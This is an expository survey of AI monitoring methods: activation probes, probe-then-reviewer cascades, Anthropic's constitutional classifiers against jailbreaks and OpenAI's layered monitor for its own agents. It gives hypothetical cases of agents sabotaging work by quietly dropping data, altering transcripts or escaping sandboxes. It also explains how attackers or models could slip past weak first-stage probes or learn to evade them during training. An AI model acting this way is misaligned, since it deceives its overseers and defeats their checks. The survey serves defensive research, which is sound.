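Two OpenAI researchers compared prompting a model with probing its internal state in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025). They tried to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews using a version of GPT-4o. Asking the model whether a passage contained harassment worked fairly well without labelled examples. With enough labelled examples, probes did better, and the gap was largest for wrong answers to factual questions. When labels were scarce, the best method was to append the question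 to the passage and run a probe on the model's internal state at the end. This method gives up much of the saving in computation because the model has to process the passage again.

Tillman and Mossing didn't let the model reason before it answered, so a modern reviewer would probably do better than their figures suggest. They also mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned on a larger set of moderation examples, matched or slightly beat their best methods. A company with many labeled examples therefore has another option that takes little compute, though a separate model still has to process the text.

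### From token scores to one score

A probe produces a score for every token, but an operator needs one score for the whole text. The simplest method is to average the token scores, but this works badly on long inputs. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 10 make up a harmful request and score 6, while the rest score −2. The average is −1.992, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

Taking the highest score instead would find the request, but it would also flag any harmless prompt that contains one stray high-scoring token. If one harmless token in a million scores that high, a 900,000-token prompt has about a 59% chance of a false alarm. Averaging scores over short windows and taking the highest average is a compromise. With ten-token windows, the harmful request still scores 6, while a stray token that scores 6 among neighbours at −2 gives a window average of only −1.2.

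*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a user's prompt. The team trained most of the probes on short prompts only, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. These long prompts were mostly computer code, and some had an attack request inserted. For comparison, the team also instructed Gemini models to classify the same prompts.

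The probe the team selected uses ten-token windows and learns which tokens in each window to weight most heavily. The table compares it with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a reviewer.

| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
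| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. MultiMax, which sums the highest token scores from ten sets of weights, missed only 0.4% of them but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. With twenty sets of weights, it flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but the training took 22 times as much computing power.

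Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates into one figure, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. On this measure, the selected probe's error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash, 2.2% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite. They claim in places that their probes outperform all the language models, but Flash and Pro did slightly better here. The error bars are wide, so it is probably fairest to call the probe's accuracy comparable to Flash's. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash to run.

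But the overall figure combines very different results. The probe was better than Flash at recognising known jailbreaks and at not flagging innocent security questions, but it missed about twice as many attacks as Flash when users built them up over several messages or disguised them as fiction. A company that expects such attacks has less reason to trust the probe than the overall figure suggests.

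Reviewing the probe's false alarms still costs money. At the earlier price of $20 a review, a false-positive rate of 0.7% would cost $0.14 per session. If one session in 100,000 caused a $10,000 loss, even a perfect monitor would save only $0.10 per session.

Google uses probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini. A probe can also serve as the first stage of a larger system. Kramár and colleagues studied only harmful requests from users and did not test whether a probe could catch an agent going wrong partway through a task.

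### Using the model's drafting layer

Many recent models have a small extra layer that speeds up text generation through speculative decoding. The layer drafts the next few tokens with little compute, and the main model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one. The drafting layer stores its own record of the text so far, which a monitor can reuse.

*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) adds an artificial token to the end of the text and has the drafting layer process it. The token is a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any real word. Training adjusts these numbers, along with the weights of an ordinary probe on the layer's output, until the probe can separate the two classes. The main model and the drafting layer stay fixed. Because the drafting layer has access to the whole text, it can combine information from distant passages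 before the probe gives its score. The system then discards the token, so the check doesn't affect what the model writes.

The table shows accuracy on four tasks with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. Harmful and harmless examples were equally common, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | Probe on the last token | MultiMax | Speculative Probing | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request contradicts the developer's instructions | 81.7% | 93.5% | 91.3% | 80.3% |
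| Reasoning repeats itself | 88.5% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 51.5% |
| Reasoning explores several hypotheses | 74.5% | 81.5% | 85.0% | 53.0% |
| Unsafe prompt, in several languages | 75.0% | 77.8% | 76.2% | 78.1% |

These figures are for one artificial token. With five, accuracy on unsafe prompts rose to 78.2%, level with GPT-5.4-mini. Two specialised eight-billion-parameter safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, scored 74.5% and 67.3%.

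A probe with about 20,000 trained parameters can beat Llama Guard, a classifier with eight billion, because the probe starts from the internal states of a 27-billion-parameter model that has already processed the prompt. Llama Guard has to interpret the prompt with its own smaller network. But Gao points out that the internal states are a fixed function of the text the model has read, so a good enough reader of the same text could do at least as well as any probe. In practice, a reviewer may be a weaker reader than the model, or may see only part of what the model saw.

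The probes' results against GPT-5.4-mini on the two reasoning tasks are less impressive than they look, because the probes learned from nearly 5,000 labels that GPT-5.4 produced using detailed criteria. GPT-5.4-mini had to judge the same transcripts from a prompt, without examples. Each task's test used only 200 transcripts, so differences of a few points between probes may be noise.

A better test is whether a probe still works on examples from another source. Zhang and colleagues trained probes for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on one set of unsafe prompts and tested them on another. MultiMax did best on the original set but fell from 80.5% to 69.0% on the new one, while Speculative Probing with two artificial tokens went from 78.2% to 79.0%. Similarly, Tillman and Mossing found that some kinds of probe trained on English lost much more accuracy than others when tested on other languages. A company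 that chooses a probe using only held-out examples from its training source could easily pick the wrong one.

Speculative Probing saves compute mainly in comparison with other probes. For a 10,000-token text and a state of 4,096 numbers, the paper's formulas give roughly 4 billion operations for MultiMax and 60 million for Speculative Probing, ignoring constant factors. A nine-billion-parameter model needs around 90 trillion operations to process the same text, so even MultiMax adds only about 0.005%. For a single check, accuracy matters far more than this difference. The method needs a good drafting layer. On MiniCPM4.1-8B, whose drafting layer came from a separate and much smaller training run, accuracy on unsafe prompts was only about 65%.

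### Running a thousand probes at once

A company may want separate probes for data theft, sabotage, deception and many other failures. Each uses little compute and memory, but the memory adds up, especially if the probes track several layers and every token. That memory is then unavailable for serving users.

*GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) reduces each probe to a short logical rule. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a model's internal state as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many features match a recognisable idea, such as a special offer or a person's name. The method records, as a yes-or-no value, whether each feature was active on the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice. It then combines a few of these values with AND, OR, NOT and similar operations. For example, a spam rule might flag a message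 that contains an offer and does not end with a name.

On 24 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, the rules used an average of 3.8 features and reached 80.5% accuracy. A probe on all 16,384 features of one layer reached 81.7%, and the best probe on the raw internal states reached 83.8%. The rules had an advantage because they could use every layer and token, while the probes had only the last token at one layer. When Spanioli and David restricted the rules to the same information, the rules fell 7.6 points behind the full-feature probe.

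In return, each rule takes about 26 kilobytes, compared with about 1 megabyte for the best ordinary probe. With 1,000 classifiers running on one graphics processor, the model kept 97–98% of its normal output speed and at least 99.8% of the memory it uses to store conversations. When ordinary probes of two heavier types also covered every layer and token, speed fell to 66–81%. Simple linear probes running on the same software kept it at 95–96%, however. Much of the saving therefore comes from processing each layer's states as they appear instead of storing them. When the probes read only the last token of one layer, every type added little overhead.

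Only 48 of the 1,000 classifiers in the GateWatch test were real, and the rest were synthetic. The test therefore measures how much computing power so many classifiers need, and nobody yet knows how accurate they would be. False alarms would be a serious problem. If each of 1,000 classifiers wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless transcripts, and their errors were independent, about 63% of those transcripts would get at least one flag.

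GateWatch is also meant to explain its flags. An ordinary probe outputs a score, and its weights mean little to a person. Someone who receives a flag may be able to see where in the transcript the score peaked, but has to work out what was wrong. GateWatch shows them which features triggered the rule. But another model writes the descriptions of those features, and they are sometimes vague or wrong. Spanioli and David have not tested whether people make better decisions with these descriptions.

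The rules did best on tasks that depend on which ideas appear in a text, such as detecting spam and clickbait, where they beat the full-feature probe by 2.6 points. They trailed the probe by 5.6 points on tasks that depend on how statements relate to each other. This suggests they may be poor at catching subtle failures, where the harm depends on how the steps fit together.

### Setting a threshold from few examples

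Gao chooses a probe's threshold using a false-alarm budget, such as 5% of harmless cases, and a set of harmless cases that played no part in training. Suppose the threshold is the highest score in that set. If the true false-positive rate were above 5%, each harmless case would have had less than a 95% chance of staying at or below the threshold. The chance that all 59 cases in a set of 59 would do so is below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. So 59 cases are enough to be 95% confident that the budget will hold. In general, a budget of α needs at least

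ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

harmless cases. A 10% budget needs 29 and a 0.1% budget about 3,000.

With more harmless cases, Gao can lower the threshold and catch more harm. For example, with a 10% budget and 100 harmless cases, the rule allows a threshold at the fifth-highest score. When harm is rare, ordinary traffic can supply most of these cases, since a harmful session with a high score would only raise the threshold. But the cases have to be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one.

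Gao tried this on four prediction tasks. The table gives the results for probes that used internal states alone.

| What the probe predicts | Harmless cases for setting the threshold | AUROC | Caught with a 5% budget | False alarms with a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a prompt involves high stakes | 69 | 0.94 | 50% | 2% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 372 | 0.93 | 72% | 9% |
| Whether an agent will obey a prompt injection | 100 | 0.80 | 5% | 19% |
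| Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold |

The AUROC figures are a poor guide to how many cases each probe would catch. In the prompt-injection test, another probe that averaged the internal states over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but with a 5% budget it caught none of the 38 harmful cases. Most harmful attempts scored higher than most harmless ones, but none scored higher than the few harmless attempts that set the threshold.

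The probe also exceeded its false-alarm budget in the same test, wrongly flagging 14 of 75 harmless cases (19%) when the budget was 10%. Gao calculates that this would happen less than 0.2% of the time if the test cases resembled those used to set the threshold. They probably did not, since the two sets contained different user tasks. The problem wasn't specific to probes, because a monitor that relied on the visible text had a false-alarm rate of 20%. With the 5% budget, that text monitor flagged under 3% of harmless cases overall but 14% of those involving the messaging app Slack, so a threshold that meets its budget on average can still produce too many false alarms for the people who handle one kind of work.

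On high-stakes prompts, the error was in the opposite direction. The method had only 69 harmless cases, so it had to set a cautious threshold, and the probe used just 2 points of its 10-point budget. With more harmless cases, the method might have set a lower threshold and the probe might have caught more.

Internal states helped in two of the four settings. At the thresholds for a 5% budget, combining them with a text classifier raised the share of high-stakes prompts caught from 38% to 64%, and the share of refusals from 61% to 72%. Gao also retrained the refusal probe to focus on performance at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.92, but with a 10% budget it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% budget made detection worse, so this method isn't yet reliable.

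The prompt-injection results come from one small model and 38 harmful cases, just short of the 40 Gao had planned for. That is too few cases to show that probes generally fail on agents, but the results show how badly a probe with a good AUROC can perform as an alarm.

The method set no threshold for the browser agent because it had only 23 independent harmless cases and needed 29 for a 10% false-positive budget. Without a threshold, the probe never raised an alarm, and a careless report could have listed its false-positive rate as zero. Twenty-three cases can support a budget of about 12% at best. To use the probe, an operator would have to accept a budget at least that high or collect more harmless cases.

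## Combining cheap and expensive monitors

If a probe is too unreliable on its own and a reviewer model is too expensive to run on every case, a company can combine them in a cascade. In a cascade, a cheap monitor checks every case, and an expensive one reads only those that the cheap monitor scores above a threshold.

Suppose a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the inference it watches, catches 95% of harmful cases and passes on 5% of all traffic. A reviewer model uses 30% as much compute as the inference it reads and catches 90% of the harmful cases it receives. The overhead is

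0.1% + (5% × 30%) = 1.6%,

compared with 30% if the reviewer read everything. Recall is 95% × 90% = 85.5%.

In general, let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the two monitors' overheads on what they read, *p* the share of traffic that the first passes on, *r*₁ the first monitor's recall and *r*₂ the second's recall on the harmful cases it receives. Then

overhead = *c*₁ + *pc*₂ and recall = *r*₁*r*₂.

The reviewer uses nearly all the monitoring compute in the example. A probe that used no compute would lower the overhead only to 1.5%, while one that passed on half as much traffic would lower it to 0.85%.

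The recall formula requires the reviewer's recall on the cases it receives, which may differ from its recall on all harmful cases. Suppose separate tests show that the probe catches 95% of all harmful cases and the reviewer catches 90%. If they miss no cases in common, the cascade misses 15%. If the reviewer would have missed everything that the probe misses, the cascade misses 10%, the same as the reviewer would alone. The cascade's recall is therefore between 85% and 90%.

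The cascade also raises fewer false alarms, because both monitors have to flag a harmless session to cause one. If a system handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, a reviewer with a 1% false-positive rate raises about 10,000 false alarms a day when it reads every session, but about 500 when it reads only the 50,000 that the probe flags. The second number would probably be higher in practice, since those sessions look more suspicious than average.

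Whether to screen sessions with a probe before the reviewer reads them depends on how often harm occurs. Suppose each agent session uses $5 of inference and a harmful one causes a $1 million loss. The cascade costs $0.08 a session, and a reviewer that reads everything costs $1.50. Suppose also that the reviewer alone would catch 90% of harmful sessions, 4.5 percentage points more than the cascade. Ignoring false alarms, the extra $1.42 a session is worth paying if more than about 1 in 32,000 sessions is harmful. A company might therefore screen its ordinary work with a probe and send its riskiest work straight to the reviewer.

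### Checking a random sample of the rest

The company could also have the reviewer read a random 5% of the sessions that the probe doesn't flag. These sessions make up 4.75% of all traffic, so reading them adds about 1.4 points of overhead and brings the total to about 3.0%. Recall rises by only 0.2 points, to 85.7%, because the probe missed only 5% of the harmful cases, the sample contains a twentieth of those, and the reviewer catches 90% of the harmful cases it reads.

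Lowering the probe's threshold would probably catch more harmful cases for the same compute. If the probe then passed on 10% of traffic and caught 98% of harmful cases, overhead would be 3.1% and overall recall 88.2%.

The random sample is useful mainly for measuring what the probe misses. If the reviewer finds two harmful sessions in a random 5% of the unflagged traffic, all the unflagged traffic probably contains about 40 that the reviewer could catch. Without the sample, the company would see only the cases that the probe flagged, and couldn't tell whether the probe had stopped detecting some kind of harm or there was none to detect.

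How quickly the company learns this depends on the base rate. Suppose one session in 1,000 involves mild misbehaviour, such as an agent exceeding its instructions. With a million sessions a day, that makes 1,000 cases, of which the probe misses 50 and the reviewer finds about two of those in the sample. If the probe's recall dropped to 50%, the reviewer would find more than 20 a day and the company could notice almost immediately. For harm that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, the reviewer would find one missed case every 44 days at the probe's original recall and one every four or five days at 50% recall.

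The company also has to separate these finds from the reviewer's mistakes. At a 1% false-positive rate, the reviewer would wrongly flag about 475 of the 47,500 sampled sessions each day, so a person or an automated system has to check the flags more carefully before the company can trust the count.

A less uniform sample can be more efficient. The company could read 20% of the sessions that score just below the threshold and 1% of the others, then count each harmful session found in the first group as five cases and each one found in the second as 100. This gives an unbiased estimate, and it catches more harm if the harmful sessions the probe misses tend to score just below the threshold. It is less useful for discovering kinds of harm that the probe was never trained on, which could have any score.

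### Anthropic's classifiers

The best-documented cascade guards Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which wasn't a cascade. One classifier read each request, and another read the answer as Claude wrote it and could stop it partway through. Both were language models that Anthropic trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers. In a test on chemical weapons, the guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, up from 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute used for inference and increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

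*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes three successive redesigns. The first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless until you know the question. This made the system harder to trick but increased the computing power it needed by half. The second put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it as a screen. The third replaced the small classifier with a probe on Claude's internal states.

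Anthropic paid people to attack each system with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | Compute, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
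| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last big saving follows from the cascade formula. In the two-classifier cascade, the first stage uses a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it reads, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so reducing the second stage's compute would have saved very little. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055 units, or an eighth of what it was.

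The cascade accounts for a factor of only about 1.8 in the earlier drop from 150% to 27.8%. The rest came from a newer model and more efficient software, which by themselves cut the computing power the large classifier needs to a third.

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% overhead if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4. The company tested the system on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in December 2025. The percentage could be higher on a smaller model, because the same classifier would use more computing power relative to the model it monitors.

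Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That figure compares the final system with the one Sharma and colleagues described. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the final system's rate is about a third lower than that. The final system refuses slightly more than the two-classifier cascade did.

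There is only weak evidence that the final system is more secure than the two-classifier cascade. Attackers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, and five in the cascade in 569,000. If the two were equally secure, attackers would still have about a 48% chance of finding at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts. The results are better evidence that Anthropic cut the computing power needed for monitoring by a factor of eight without making the system much easier to break.

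### Turning two scores into one decision

Once two monitors have scored a case, the company needs a rule for combining the scores. It could flag a case when both scores are high, when either is high, or when the average is high. The best rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how common a combination of scores is among harmful cases divided by how common it is among harmless ones.

Suppose each monitor gives only a high or a low score.

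| Probe | Reviewer | Share of harmful cases | Share of harmless cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 60% | 0.5% | 120 |
| Low | High | 15% | 0.5% | 30 |
| High | Low | 20% | 4.5% | 4.4 |
| Low | Low | 5% | 94.5% | 0.05 |

If the company can tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, it should flag the first two rows, which catches 75% of the harm. If it can tolerate only 0.75%, it should flag the first row and a random half of the second, which catches 67.5%. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other rule based on the same scores catches more harm at the same false-alarm rate. The reasoning is the same as for a fixed budget, except that the limit is on false alarms.

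When harm is rare, even a case in the first row is probably harmless. The odds of harm after the checks are the odds before them multiplied by the ratio. If one case in 100,000 is harmful, a case in that row has only about a 1 in 800 chance of being harmful.

Real scores are continuous, and a company rarely has enough harmful examples to estimate the ratio for every combination of scores. If the monitors' errors are independent, it can estimate a ratio for each monitor and multiply the ratios, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. A probe's score before conversion to a probability is a logarithm of the odds of harm, so adding the scores of two well-calibrated monitors comes close to the ideal rule. Anthropic's final system does something similar for exchanges that the probe passes to the classifier, adding 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's.

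When errors aren't independent, multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence. In the table, a high probe score has a ratio of 80% / 5%, or 16, and a high reviewer score has a ratio of 75% / 1%, or 75. Multiplying them gives 1,200, which is ten times the true figure for two high scores. Harmless cases that score high on one monitor often score high on the other too, so the second high score adds less evidence than it would alone.

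Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information. The scores of the probe and a language-model classifier were less correlated than the scores of two classifiers of different sizes. Combining the probe with the classifier also blocked more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although the probe uses far less computing power than a classifier. They chose the weights for each pair using the same examples on which they tested it, which inflates the results, but for the probe and the classifier, equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones.

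A cascade can be more accurate than its strongest stage if the stages' errors are independent. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found this in some of their tests, even though they didn't average the stages' scores, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Suppose the first stage sends the reviewer 99% of harmful cases and half of harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the reviewer's, it halves the reviewer's false alarms and loses only 1% of the harmful cases the reviewer would have caught. The company can then lower the reviewer's threshold and catch more harm than the reviewer could alone at the same false-alarm rate.

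### Choosing which cases to check again

A second check that uses more computing power is worth running only if its result could change what the company does, so the most suspicious cases may not be the best ones to use it on.

Suppose blocking a harmless action costs $20 in lost work and allowing a harmful one costs $10,000. The company should then block an action if the chance of harm is above about 0.2%. It can get a second opinion from a reviewer that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

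| Chance of harm, from the probe | Best action without the reviewer | Expected cost | Best action with the reviewer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Block | $16.00 | Block, whatever the verdict | $16.00 |
| 0.2% | Block or allow | about $20.00 | Follow the verdict | about $3.00 |
| 0.001% | Allow | $0.10 | Allow, whatever the verdict | $0.10 |

The reviewer's verdict should not change the company's decision on the most or least suspicious action. The company should still block the most suspicious one after a favourable verdict, which would lower the chance of harm from 20% to about 2.6%, and still allow the least suspicious one after an unfavourable verdict, which would raise the chance to about 0.02%. The reviewer is therefore useful only for the middle action, where it saves $17.

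Kramár and colleagues built this kind of cascade for Gemini, with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if its score is above the upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model. The simplest version places the thresholds the same distance above and below the probe's usual cutoff. Choosing them separately works at least as well, because a missed attack and a false alarm aren't equally harmful.

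When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of the prompts, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Sending Flash more prompts beyond the best point increased the error, presumably because Flash then overruled the probe on cases where the probe was more accurate. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can outperform Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. That figure probably comes from a setting that uses Flash less often, since judging 8% of prompts should cost about a twelfth as much as judging all of them.

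Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, even though the estimates understated Pro's cost by leaving out the text it generates while reasoning. However, the error bars for most settings overlap, and Kramár and colleagues identified the best settings from the test results. The cascade may therefore be only about as accurate as Flash alone, but it would still cost much less.

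The company also has to choose a monitor for the second check, and the most accurate one may not catch the most additional cases. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of harmful cases. A larger reviewer reads the same transcripts and catches 90%, including everything the smaller one catches. A check of network logs catches only 60%, but its misses are unrelated to the reviewer's. Adding the larger reviewer raises recall to 90%, while adding the log check catches 60% of the remaining 20% and raises recall to 92%. If the two options cost the same and raise equally many false alarms, the company should choose the log check, even though it is less accurate on its own.

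A company with several monitors has to decide which to run, in what order and on which cases. *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies the best ways to combine monitors under a cost limit. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cite that paper but chose a simple two-stage design for their own work.

With two monitors, a computer can find the best plan by trying them all on labelled examples. If the company sorts the probe's scores into ten bands, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) ways to choose which bands the reviewer reads. The company discards the plans that exceed its budget, uses the likelihood ratio to decide which cases each remaining plan should flag, and picks the plan with the highest recall. If there are only a few dozen harmful examples, that plan may have scored best by luck, so the company should test it on new examples.

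### OpenAI's four layers

In a post on 29 October 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system that looks for misbehaviour by OpenAI's own agents rather than dangerous requests from users. The system has four layers, each of which examines a case in more depth than the last.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI tunes them to catch as many problems as possible and accepts some false alarms. This makes sense for a first stage, because a false alarm only leads to an extra reading by the next layer.

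OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag to the next layer. Diario TI reports that the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. The sample therefore serves the measuring purpose described above, and drawing it uniformly makes sense because nobody knows what score the probes would give an unknown problem.

Layer 1 is a reviewer model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. It has the same context the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.

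Layer 2 is an investigating agent that takes over when the reviewer flags something. Long-running agents summarise their earlier work when they run out of room, so the reviewer's excerpt may leave out something important. The investigator can read the transcripts from before those summaries, look up the purpose of an evaluation, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. If an agent attacked a server, for example, the investigator could find out whether the attack was part of the test.

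OpenAI runs two kinds of investigator. Security investigators look for incidents that may need someone to intervene, such as an agent escaping from its sandbox. Alignment investigators look for behaviour that is worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. Separating them allows a different threshold for each, which is useful because waking an engineer for a false alarm is much more disruptive than adding an uninteresting transcript to a research file.

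Layer 3 compares the transcript with outside evidence, including network logs, other system records and information about past incidents. A security investigator uses this evidence to decide whether to alert a person. OpenAI applies this layer to sensitive work, including evaluations, reinforcement-learning runs and internal use of Codex. For other work, layer 2's security investigator can alert people directly.

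Network logs, for example, add information that is missing from an agent's transcript. The agent may report that it downloaded a software package, while the logs show a connection to an outside server that isn't in the transcript. Another model reading the same transcript couldn't discover the connection, however capable it was.

OpenAI skips layer 0 for its largest reinforcement-learning runs and internal Codex traffic because of "the sensitivity of the probes", according to NDTV Profit, which doesn't elaborate. Perhaps the probes would flag so much of this traffic that screening would save little. If the probe in the original example flagged 80% of traffic, the cascade's overhead would be 24.1% instead of 30%, and the cascade would still miss whatever the probe failed to flag. Or the probes may miss too much for work where a miss could do serious harm, which would also be a good reason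 to skip them.

According to Diario TI, the October post also gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how much harmful activity the probes miss on the work where OpenAI does use them.

### What the first stage throws away

A later stage can't recover a case that an earlier one has discarded. In the original example, a perfect reviewer would raise recall from 85.5% to 95%, and spending more on the second stage couldn't raise it further.

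The limit can be much lower for particular kinds of harm. Suppose 90% of harmful cases are obvious and the probe catches all of them, while the other 10% are subtle and it catches half. Its average recall is 95%, but the reviewer never sees half of the subtle cases, which are the ones the company bought an expensive reviewer to find. A first stage should therefore have a recall target for each important kind of harm, as well as a target for average recall.

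The likelihood-ratio table shows another version of the problem. The cases in its second row, with a low probe score and a high reviewer score, are the second most suspicious group, but in a cascade the reviewer never reads them. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless cases, the cascade can flag the first row and about a ninth of the third, catching 62% of the harm, compared with 75% when the reviewer reads everything.

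An attacker can make this worse by concentrating on the weaker monitor. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that if an attacker gets the first stage to rate a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the prompt will never reach the stronger model. They found that using a probe as the first stage could cut the computing power needed more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy, but the people who wrote their test attacks were targeting other classifiers and didn't know about the probe.

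Anthropic says that a model's internal states are harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had been more cautious, because a probe is part of the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. Later tests support Anthropic's claim to some extent. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. But nobody in the paid programme found such a method for the two-classifier cascade either, and expert attackers outside the programme later found one, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

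These tests all involved people trying to misuse a model. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic's system nor Google's deals with a model that learns to evade probes during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's system has to deal with this because it monitors models during reinforcement learning. To avoid rewarding concealment, OpenAI leaves a training sample's reward unchanged when the sample triggers a monitor. This removes the direct incentive to hide from the monitors, but other training could still have the side effect of teaching a model internal states that a probe fails to recognise.

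Adding monitors helps only if they fail on different cases. Suppose each of several reviewers misses 20% of harmful cases. If their errors were independent, three of them together would miss only 0.8%. But suppose half of each reviewer's misses are cases that every reviewer misses because the transcript contains no sign of the harm, perhaps because the agent altered it. If the other misses are independent, a second reviewer reduces the share missed from 20% to about 11%, a third reduces it to just over 10%, and further reviewers can't bring it below 10%. To catch the rest, the company needs a monitor that reads something other than the transcript.

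## What extra monitoring compute buys on subtle failures

Suppose a company asks an agent to compare its spam filter with a proposed replacement on 1,000 test emails. The old filter gets 50 wrong and the new one gets 70 wrong. If the agent deletes the database that holds the emails, almost any monitor that reads its commands will notice. But the agent might instead leave out 40 emails that it describes as malformed, all of which only the new filter got wrong. The error rates are then 5.2% for the old filter and 3.1% for the new one, so the company installs the worse filter.

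This failure is subtle because removing malformed data is routine. To discover it, someone has to open the 40 emails or repeat the comparison with them included. In its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, OpenAI warns of similar failures in AI research, where corrupted code or results "may look like ordinary work" and still compromise the safety measures for later models.

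A company that wants to catch more subtle failures can spend compute in four ways:

- It can use a more capable reviewer model.
- It can let the reviewer reason for longer.
- It can give the reviewer more information, such as the agent's chain of thought or the 40 missing emails.
- It can make the agent itself reason more, so that there is more to read.

A more capable reviewer, or one that reasons for longer, makes better use of the evidence it has. Extra information and extra reasoning by the agent add evidence. To see why the difference matters, let *v* be the share of harmful cases in which the reviewer has any evidence of harm, and *k* the share of those cases that it recognises. In the other harmful cases, the reviewer can't tell harm from ordinary work, so it flags them at its false-positive rate, *f*. Then

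recall = *vk* + (1 − *v*)*f*.

With a false-positive rate of 1%, this gives:

| Harmful cases with evidence (*v*) | Share of those recognised (*k*) | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 20.6% |
| 40% | 75% | 30.6% |
| 40% | 100% | 40.6% |
| 80% | 50% | 40.2% |

A reviewer that made perfect use of the evidence would catch hardly any more than a mediocre one with twice as much evidence.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes two ways a chain-of-thought monitor can fail. The model may not have written down the relevant information, or the monitor may not understand what the model wrote. Some omissions are harmless. If a model skips "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication, a monitor that knows this can still follow the working.

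### How OpenAI tests monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces 13 evaluations, which the paper *Monitoring Monitorability* presents in full. In each one, a model does a task and a monitor answers a question about how the model did it. The evaluations are of three kinds:

- In an intervention test, researchers change one thing about the task, such as adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
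- In a process test, the task has only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
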